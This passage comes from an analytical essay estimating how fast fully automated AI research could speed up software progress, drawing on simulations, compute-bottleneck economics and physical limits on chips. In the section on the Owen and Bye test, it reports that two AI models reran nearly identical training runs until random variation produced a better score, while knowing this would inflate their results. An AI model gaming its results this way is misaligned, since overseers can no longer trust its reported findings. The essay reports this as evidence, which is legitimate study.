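2. Multiply by 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next one. The 0.3 reflects crowding and the limited compute for experiments. At r = 1.2 the factor is 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days.
3. Lower r by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, and repeat.

| Doubling | r at its start | Days it takes | Total days |
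|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 | 33 |
| 4th | 1.16 | 10.3 | 43 |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 | 152 |
| 32nd | 0.78 | 13.0 | 312 |
| 35th | 0.74 | 15.8 | 356 |
| 40th | 0.67 | 24.2 | 458 |

The company makes a year of software progress in its first six weeks. The pace then rises by only a third before it starts to fall, so there isn't much of an explosion. Most of the gain comes from the initial speed-up, and the feedback loop mainly keeps that speed-up from fading. After a year, software has doubled 35 times, which is 4.4 years of AI progress. Hardware growing at its usual rate would bring the total to almost five years.

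Six orders of magnitude take 40 doublings at Greenblatt's rate of 15-fold a year, which the company completes in 15 months. They take 48 doublings at the tenfold rate. Progress is slowing quickly by the 40th doubling, so the eight extra doublings raise the total to 26 months.

Changing r affects the outcome far more. If r starts at 2.4, twice the median, the 40th doubling comes after about three and a half months. If it starts at 0.6, software doubles only 12 times in the first year, which amounts to a year and a half of progress. Hardware adds another half a year, making two years of progress in one, close to the 2.1-fold speed-up from Davidson's calculator for a loop that never becomes self-accelerating.

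Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range. These are their results for software progress alone:

| Years of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 or more | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to round these to about 60% and 20%. Six orders of magnitude is five or six years of progress, which falls between the two rows, and interpolating suggests a probability of roughly 35% to 45%. In most of the runs that reach three years of progress, the company needs only four months, because a large initial speed-up and a high r both take effect early. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a new approach to AI. At recent rates, that would take 30 orders of magnitude, which is further than they think software can improve.

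In another version, in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to 32%. This version starts further from the ceiling and with a higher r, 1.7, since researchers haven't yet used up the easy ideas.

Greenblatt's median of five years, in his Redwood Research essay, is a little more optimistic than the simulation but well within its range, and with growing hardware the two almost agree. The two forecasts are not independent, so neither is much of a check on the other. *AI 2027* forecasts a faster rise, relying more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without help. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20% chance of anything faster than that scenario's median forecast.

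### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the hand calculation, the workforce doubles every 9 to 16 days for most of the year. A real company can't train a new model that often. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the generation time, the time needed to complete one cycle of the loop, limits acceleration in a way the usual equation doesn't show.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, so each gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice AI improves in steps. A model helps to design its successor, which can start work only after the company has trained it. If each step takes at least some minimum time, a limited number of steps fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't reach infinity by any given date.

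The curve becomes vertical only if the steps keep getting shorter quickly enough. If the first step takes half a year, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, infinitely many steps fit into one year, and capability grows without limit within that year even if every step adds the same small amount. If the steps shrink more slowly, lasting a year, then half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit and the curve never becomes vertical. Ord concludes that shortening the steps matters more for a true singularity than making each one larger.

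He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops can take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself. But these cover a small part of what makes a model good at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements unless the model changes too. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a fast but steady exponential rate once the steps can't get any shorter, and then flatten near some ceiling.

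None of this rules out six orders of magnitude in a year. A large training run now takes about three months. If each step takes that long, a company gets four steps a year, and each would have to multiply effective compute by about 32. With monthly steps, each would have to multiply it by about 3.2.

The delay also weakens the feedback. Suppose Davidson and Houlden's median company can update its workforce only every three months. Between updates, the same researchers face harder and harder problems, so their progress slows until the next update. Software then doubles about 23 times in the first year instead of 35, which amounts to just under three years of progress instead of 4.4. This is a pessimistic case, because a company can install some improvements immediately, such as better ways of running an existing model or giving it extra training.

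Davidson and Houlden also tested the effect of retraining and found that it hardly changed their results. They assume that a company can spend some of its efficiency gains on shorter training runs. Whenever the pace of progress doubles, training time has to halve, which uses up one doubling of software. They roughly estimate that doubling the pace takes five doublings of software when r is above 1, so retraining would raise that to six. Ord disagrees with them about whether training runs can keep getting shorter. He accepts that they can shrink a good deal, but expects a minimum that no amount of research would remove. He recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

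He also says that a loop without a singularity could still be dangerous. If automation made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, a company would still make a decade of progress every year.

### What AI companies have seen so far

No company has fully automated its research, so nobody can test these models directly, but evidence from partial automation shows whether the feedback loop is getting stronger.

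*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong recursive self-improvement currently is by multiplying three quantities. If the product is above 1, AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power.

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- Capability rises by about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).
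- The remaining quantity is how much more research gets done for each additional point of capability. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be at least 15%.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so the feedback loop had a little under 60% of the strength it would need. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker than that.

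But the threshold is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency has grown sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues found for recent models, and research inputs have still only tripled, the return to research is 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, the level already reached. Research inputs may also have more than tripled, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% already reached is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest models probably add more than 9% per point.

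The companies have reported different results. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to extra compute and organisational investment. This is weak evidence about full automation, because humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But it does show that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without much visible effect on the pace of progress.

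In a late November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements. Both could be true if progress would otherwise have slowed, since AI could then contribute a lot to each new model without changing the overall trend.

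OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, measured by how badly its models predict OpenAI's own code. METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

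The sevenfold speed-up is in how fast loss falls, so it can't be compared directly with the 9 to 12 times that six orders of magnitude would require. If loss had kept a fixed relationship to the logarithm of effective compute, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that effective compute was growing by about eight orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.2. Measured capabilities have risen far more slowly than that. When METR looked directly at capabilities at Anthropic, it found that they were improving only about twice as fast as before.

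The acceleration may partly reflect a low baseline in the earlier years. OpenAI's largest advance of that period, its first reasoning model, came from reinforcement learning and barely changed the loss. If the company then returned to pretraining, loss would fall faster even if its research as a whole had not sped up much. OpenAI's models may also have improved more at predicting the company's own code than at predicting other text. The acceleration is still evidence that pretraining can be improved, and it came in the same months that AI took over much of the company's coding.

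It might also be temporary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training where it can easily check its results, while other parts stay as they were. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute, reducing one's compute use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. After that, progress depends on the process that AI has not yet learned to improve.

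## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments prevent it?

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and this takes chips. In the year after full automation, a company might have a thousand times as much research labour as before, while its stock of chips grew perhaps 2.5-fold. If every idea needs an experiment, most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting to run one. The company could cut wasteful experiments, but once those were gone, progress would slow down, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

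Davidson thinks a software intelligence explosion is plausible, but calls a shortage of computing power for experiments the best objection to it. The strength of this objection depends on how easily labour can replace experiments.

### What a thousandfold increase in labour would buy

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using 10% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 1. If they use only 7% more, it is about 0.7. When the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, but when it is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits total output.

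The standard formula is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. All three start at 1, and the halves give labour and compute equal weight. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L), so 1,000 times the labour with the same compute makes progress about 32 times as fast (√1,000).

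An elasticity of 0.5 describes a project that needs six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take six months, so progress could never be more than twice as fast.

| Elasticity | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
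| 10/11 (0.91) | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 5/6 (0.83) | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Gaining six orders of magnitude in a year requires software to improve at roughly 9 to 12 times the recent pace. At an elasticity of 0.7, that is impossible no matter how many researchers the company has or how clever they are. At 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour is just about enough initially.

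The result also depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute two-thirds of the weight at an elasticity of 1, so 1,000 times the labour makes progress only 10 times as fast. This weighting also cuts the returns to research to about a third, which is too low for progress to accelerate. A shortage of compute can therefore slow progress even when it doesn't put a ceiling on its speed.

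A ceiling on the speed of software progress would have most of its effect after the first day. In the median case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, automation makes software progress eight times as fast, and each later doubling of the workforce adds another 23%. If eight times were the ceiling, extra researchers would add nothing, and each doubling of software would take about 20% longer than the one before because ideas keep getting harder to find. Software would double 11 times in the first year instead of 35. That amounts to 1.4 years of AI progress (about 1.6 orders of magnitude) instead of 4.4.

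### Two estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on four AI research companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the rental price of chips.

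The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. But research on larger models may need larger experiments, so they tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its biggest models. That version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

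An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that over some period wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and companies use 100 times as much compute per researcher. Relative prices have changed tenfold and relative quantities a hundredfold, so the elasticity is 2. But suppose the companies' biggest training runs have also grown 200-fold. An experiment at that scale now costs 20 times as much as before, and companies run half as many per researcher. The price has risen 20-fold but the quantity has only halved, so the elasticity is about 0.2.

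Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments, the main input to the second estimate, the same in every year. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

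The estimate of 2.58 is based on better data, but it isn't stable, and a different way of calculating the price of compute lowers it to 0.89. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below 1, the line between complements and substitutes. The difference from 1 is small in practice, because with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times the old pace, far above what six orders of magnitude in a year would need.

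Whitfill and Wu also work out that, with compute fixed and an elasticity below 1, an intelligence explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. They find this implausible, since a fixed staff of humans could then have set off an explosion without AI.

### Can smaller experiments do the job?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett set out the sceptical case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They point out that among the software fields they compared, AI had the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each at three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, although it can't show how well labour might replace them. To estimate that, they use US manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. They argue that at that value,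 a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Erdil and Barnett add that researchers had already automated much of their programming, first with software libraries and then with language models, without any dramatic acceleration. That argument is weaker now, because METR has found capabilities at Anthropic improving about twice as fast as before. Erdil and Barnett call their own evidence low in quality, and they conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely but don't rule it out.

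Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, he reports, and he gives several reasons not to apply them to AI research:

- They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. A software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.
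- They measure the effect of more workers, not of better or faster ones. Eight AI researchers, asked how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, gave a median answer of six times.
- Most cover short periods. Over decades, companies reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, and the elasticity ends up close to 1. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.
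- A washing-machine factory can't make a thousandth of a washing machine to see whether the design works, but an AI company can train a very small model.

The last of these matters most. Davidson thinks that with unlimited labour a company could get much more from its chips by running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping the hopeless ones early and making all its code more efficient. He finds a ceiling below 10 times the current pace implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This is mostly a judgement about what clever researchers could do, informed by conversations with people in the field. Someone who expects less from better-designed experiments can accept a low ceiling, which Davidson grants is a reasonable position to explore.

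He also argues for counting experiments rather than compute. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips, so the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of researchers. This could be enough to stop progress from slowing. In the case above, where software progress has hit a ceiling at eight times the old pace, that would take about 20% more experiments with each doubling of software. At Davidson and Houlden's exchange rate, each doubling of software makes training about 1.4 times as efficient, which allows about 40% more experiments.

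That works only if experiments on models of a given ability stay informative as the company's best models improve. If researchers always need experiments near the size of the largest training run, each experiment takes as many chip-hours as before, and better software doesn't let them run more. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this same point.

In support of small experiments, Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This counts against the idea that researchers need a steady supply of near-frontier experiments. But total compute for experiments rose enormously over the same decade, so we can't tell from this record what happens when it stops rising.

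Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer about six times as efficient as its predecessor even in tiny training runs. A small test would therefore have shown that it was better, but would have badly underestimated its advantage at full size. Knowing which method is better may be enough for a company choosing between them. A method that helps only large models is harder to find with small tests, unless researchers can predict from several of them how its advantage will grow.

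Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't hold back the early stages of a software explosion but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that a company could gain at least five orders of magnitude of effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

### Cutting a laboratory's compute fivefold

People who work at AI companies have some feel for what happens when they lose access to chips, so it is natural to imagine a laboratory that keeps its human staff but loses four-fifths of its compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, progress would be 2.2 times slower. Many people would find that about right. Researchers would drop their least promising experiments first and plan the rest more carefully.

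The answer is little help in estimating the ceiling. Progress would be 2.4 times slower at an elasticity of 0.83, 2.6 times slower at 0.7, and three times slower at 0.5. Nobody can tell 2.2 from 2.6 by intuition, yet the elasticities that imply them give speed-ups of 32 and 4.5 when labour rises a thousandfold.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes experiments to measure the effect, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Modest cuts would again make it hard to tell the four elasticities apart, because the predicted results are so close. A company would learn more by giving some teams 100 times as much AI labour and the same chips as everyone else. The formula predicts that those teams would progress 10, 6, 3.7 and 2 times as fast at the four elasticities.

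### How well AI uses experiments now

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal compares models with human experts to measure how much a better researcher can get out of the same chips, which is one part of Davidson's claim. A model has a multiplier of 2 if it needs 10 chip-hours to reach a score that took the best human attempt 20. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3.

A multiplier of this kind acts like extra compute, so it raises the ceiling in proportion. At an elasticity of 0.7, a ceiling of 5 times the old pace would become almost 12 times, about the pace needed for six orders of magnitude in a year. But this assumes that the human experts were as good as the people who now choose experiments at AI companies. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a company's best researchers might well beat them.

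Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether more thinking can replace experiments. They made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep working while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model read more of the literature, wrote down predictions before seeing results, and set conditions for abandoning an experiment early. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, and the total cost rose by 53%. The 95% interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement might be chance, but efficiency also rose with thinking time across the lower thinking settings.

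These results support Davidson's view of small experiments more than a forecast for a whole company. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems where scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little random error, whereas an AI company may wait weeks to learn whether a change helps its largest model. Because the problems were chosen in advance, the results also don't measure how well the models can identify problems worth solving. And because every attempt ran its experiments in sequence, a multiplier of 2 means reaching a result in half the time on one chip, not that a company could do the same research with half as many chips running side by side.

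Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what would happen if the multiplier did carry over to AI companies and kept rising at its recent rate. They added it to the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which had left out research taste. In the resulting model, progress at a fully automated company sustains itself over most of the plausible range of inputs. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations.

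Owen and Bye set a harder test, asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to match a recent human invention that neither had seen. The invention was a way to train a model after pretraining, in which the model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times the TasteVal budget, and no internet access.

Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also used compute to repeat nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, although their working shows they knew this would inflate the results. An automated laboratory that used its chips this way would make its shortage worse, and someone would have to use more compute to check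 its claims.

The test covers a single method, and Owen and Bye picked one that had worked. They didn't count how many chip-hours humans spent on ideas that failed, or ask human researchers to invent something equally good in 3,000 hours. So the 15% measures how far the models got towards one successful invention, and can't be converted into a multiplier on compute. Both models are now out of date. Two newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, but they already knew of the human method, and they still fell short of it.

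Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar test without internet access and found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No model produced a fundamentally new method. Current AI therefore seems good at getting the most from a given number of experiments when refining known ideas. It is much less clear that it can find the new ideas that would allow a long series of improvements, and more chips wouldn't obviously fix that.

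### One stock of chips

The calculations so far treat labour and compute as separate, but AI researchers also run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers as separate inputs, either of which could hold up progress. A company has to divide its chips among experiments, AI researchers, training and serving customers. Theoretical work has not yet modelled this division. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, leaves it to future research.

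An automated company would therefore be more sensitive to a loss of chips than one with human researchers. If it lost four-fifths of its compute, it would lose four-fifths of both its AI researchers and its experiments. With Davidson and Houlden's allowance for crowding and an elasticity of 1, progress would be about 3.6 times slower, compared with 2.2 times for the laboratory with human staff.

The company can also ease a shortage of experiments by moving chips to where they are most useful. Suppose it has 1,000 times its old labour and uses equal numbers of chips for AI researchers and experiments. If it shuts down nine-tenths of the researchers and uses their chips for experiments, it has 100 times its old labour and 1.9 times as many experiments. At an elasticity of 0.7, this raises the pace from 4.5 to 6.5 times the old one. At an elasticity of 1, the same move cuts the pace from 32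 to 14 times the old one. Even at 0.7 the gain is limited, because moving all the researchers' chips would only double the number of experiments.

How companies divide their chips is therefore evidence about the elasticity. A company that finds extra AI researchers nearly useless will stop giving them chips. For now the trend is in the opposite direction. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, while its staff's use of AI agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold. But a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, so OpenAI has shown only that its first AI workers were worth more than the experiments they displaced, which would be true at almost any elasticity. The shortage would show up later, when AI researchers already used a large part of the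 company's chips and it had to decide whether to run more of them.

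## How far away are the physical limits?

Research can't improve software forever, because any given stock of chips can only do so much. Davidson and Houlden's simulation sets this limit at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond full automation. To judge whether a millionfold gain is possible within it, we need to know where those numbers come from.

Their estimate of how far software could surpass the human brain also went into Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note. The note estimates how much effective compute could still grow through better software, better chips and more chips, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

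### Software and the human brain

No theory gives the least computation with which a machine could learn to do research. The human brain is the one existing system that has learned to do it, so Forethought uses the brain as a benchmark and puts a person's lifetime learning at about 10²⁴ operations. We can rebuild that figure from quantities that Davidson and Houlden use elsewhere in their paper:

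1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Treat each as one adjustable parameter.
2. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. Count one piece of data per second.
3. Training a neural network takes roughly six operations per parameter for each piece of data. The total is 6 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²³, or about 10²⁴.

Spread over 30 years, that is 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the top speed of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023.

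All three inputs are uncertain. The eyes and ears arguably deliver far more than one piece of data a second, and ten a second would raise the total to 10²⁵. Nobody knows how much arithmetic a synapse is equivalent to. The estimate also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began. This may not matter much, because the human genome holds at most about 10⁹ bits, far too few to specify 10¹⁴ synapses one by one. The estimate could easily be 10 or 100 times too high or too low.

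To compare the brain with an AI system, Forethought assumed in March 2025 that the jump in training compute from GPT-4 to a future GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gives 10²⁹ operations. Such a model would use 100,000 times as much compute as a person's learning, so software could still improve by at least five orders of magnitude. In August, Davidson and Houlden assumed that the first AI to automate research fully would take 10²⁸ operations, which reduces the gap to four orders of magnitude, with a range of two to six.

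That comparison holds only if the AI also needs about as much computing power to run as a brain does. Current models seem to need much less. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter and 100 tokens a minute, the pace of an inner monologue, that is 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. The brain's figure of 10¹⁵ is several hundred times higher. An AI that matched a researcher at that rate would already run far more efficiently than the brain, though it would not learn more efficiently, so the brain would be weaker evidence of how much room is left.

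### Gains beyond the brain

Software could surpass the human brain. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a machine might learn more efficiently than a person.

| Source of gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for each synapse | 10–100,000 | Calculation from a rule for language models |
| More time on relevant material | 3–10 | Rough estimate from hours of study |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 | Guess |
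| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | Guess |
| Combining the traits that make some people abler | 3–10 | Guess |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30 | Guess |
| Faster communication between copies | 3–10 | Guess |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,300, or 3.9 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 9 × 10¹³, or 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden think 14 orders is extreme and suspect that they have counted some gains twice, so they cut the top of the range to 10. Adding the resulting 4 to 10 orders to the gap of 2 to 6 gives their total of 6 to 16 orders.

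The data item contributes more than any other at the high end, and is the only one based on a formula. Under the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against its data, a network should be trained on about 20 data points per parameter. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ data points but gets 10⁹, about two million times too few. A smaller network with more data could perform equally well with much less compute. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, calculated that this would save 4.5 orders of magnitude of compute.

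Taken literally, this means a learner of the brain's kind could match an adult after about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1% of what it took to train GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph. Either the brain's way of learning is vastly better than GPT-2's, or a rule fitted to language models doesn't apply to brains. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a different rule, which is why their range for this item starts at only 10. They also define the gains as extra ability from the same compute, which may differ in size from the gains in reaching the same ability with less compute.

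The other items are supported by arguments but not by measurements. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts only to what happens nearby, whereas a training program can update a whole network at once. The brain also can't reuse the same parameters in several places the way Transformers do. Evolution leaves bad designs in place, such as a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it started. None of this shows whether the gain is 3-fold or 100-fold. Chips have constraints too, such as slow access to memory. And evolution could adapt the brain's hardware and learning method to each other, while a company working only on software has to take its chips as they are.

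Past progress gives some reason to doubt that gains this large are possible. Davidson and Houlden note that Epoch AI found a hundredfold gain in the efficiency of training a GPT-2-level model over three years, but no example of a much larger gain over any period. A fixed stock of chips could also prevent some gains, because certain methods help only in larger training runs, although Davidson thinks this effect is small.

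However, all these figures cover only training efficiency. Improvements after pretraining and more efficient ways of running a model would add to them.

### Smaller training runs leave less room

Both of Forethought's starting points now look high. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took considerably fewer. So part of the improvement Forethought expected after full automation has already happened.

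The table recalculates the room left below the physical limits for different training runs. It uses Davidson and Houlden's uncertainty of two orders of magnitude either way for the gap, and their estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain.

| Training run (operations) | Gap to human learning | Total room | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (Davidson and Houlden) | 4 orders | 6–16 orders | 11 |
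| 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 orders | 5–15 orders | 10 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 orders | 4–14 orders | 9 |

Forethought's March estimate, which starts from 10²⁹, was 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. Starting from 10²⁶ instead makes it 6 to 12, with a midpoint of 9. Assuming smaller training runs lowers the August estimate by two orders and the March estimate by three.

The correction should probably take away no more than that, because no Claude model has fully automated AI research and the first model to do so may well be larger. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would leave a midpoint of 10.

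Some of the lost room is also still available on existing hardware, which could support much larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that this data centre in Memphis has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, 35 times the 10²⁶ that Kaplan mentions. A company with a site like that could gain one and a half orders of magnitude in training compute without new ideas or chips, but it would have to take the machines away from its AI researchers and experiments for those three months.

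### How much better chips can get

Forethought measures chip technology by the number of operations a chip can perform for each joule of energy. Physics limits this number for any computer that erases information. A bit can be 0 or 1, but after erasure it is 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states have become one, and the laws of thermodynamics require the computer to release heat in exchange. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

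E = kT ln 2

T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the rest is multiplication and division:

1. kT is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
2. Multiplying by ln 2 (0.693) gives 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit.
3. One joule therefore pays for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, which Forethought rounds to 3 × 10²⁰.
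4. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so eight bits disappear. Forethought allows ten, to cover intermediate steps, and gets 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
5. Today's chips manage about 10¹³, so the limit is three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Colossus 2 gives a rough check on today's figure. Its 1.1 million H100-equivalents draw 946 megawatts, which comes to 1.2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. An 8-bit operation might take about a quarter of the energy, in which case the site would perform about 5 × 10¹² per joule, 6.8 orders of magnitude short of Landauer's limit.

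Chips built with today's technology will stop improving long before that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all current processors. Such a chip uses energy mainly to switch its transistors and to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance of the wires × voltage²)

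For each quantity, the estimate uses a range for the best value that engineers might achieve. For example, a switch would take between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The number of switches per operation ranges from 30 to 3,000. The low end is based on a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which has around 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time. The high end is for a chip with more control circuitry. Drawing values from these ranges at random many times gave a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ on 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so the room for improvement is about 207-fold, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so one standard deviation either side gives a range from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

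The CMOS limit is far below Landauer's for three reasons. Using mid-range estimates, each switch takes about 60 times Landauer's minimum energy, because a bit stored with too little energy would flip at random. An operation also needs about 300 switches, compared with the ten erasures assumed for Landauer's limit. Together these two differences lower the limit by a factor of 1,800, and the energy needed to charge the wires lowers it by another factor of four.

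Technologies other than CMOS also have to be reliable. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu think that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy. If that is true of every technology that erases bits, the room for improvement is 4.5 to 5.5 orders of magnitude, not 6.5.

Reversible computing could in principle exceed both limits. A reversible circuit never discards information, so it can run its steps backwards and recover most of the energy it used. Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy for these steps because it applies only to erasure. However, the circuit has to move charge slowly to avoid wasting energy as heat, and it must store or undo intermediate results that an ordinary chip would overwrite. Engineers would also have to redesign chips substantially to keep the signals synchronised. Forethought gives no figure for the gain, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu leave reversible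 designs out of their estimate.

None of this would contribute much within a year. The energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, so even a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years at that pace.

### How many more chips could run

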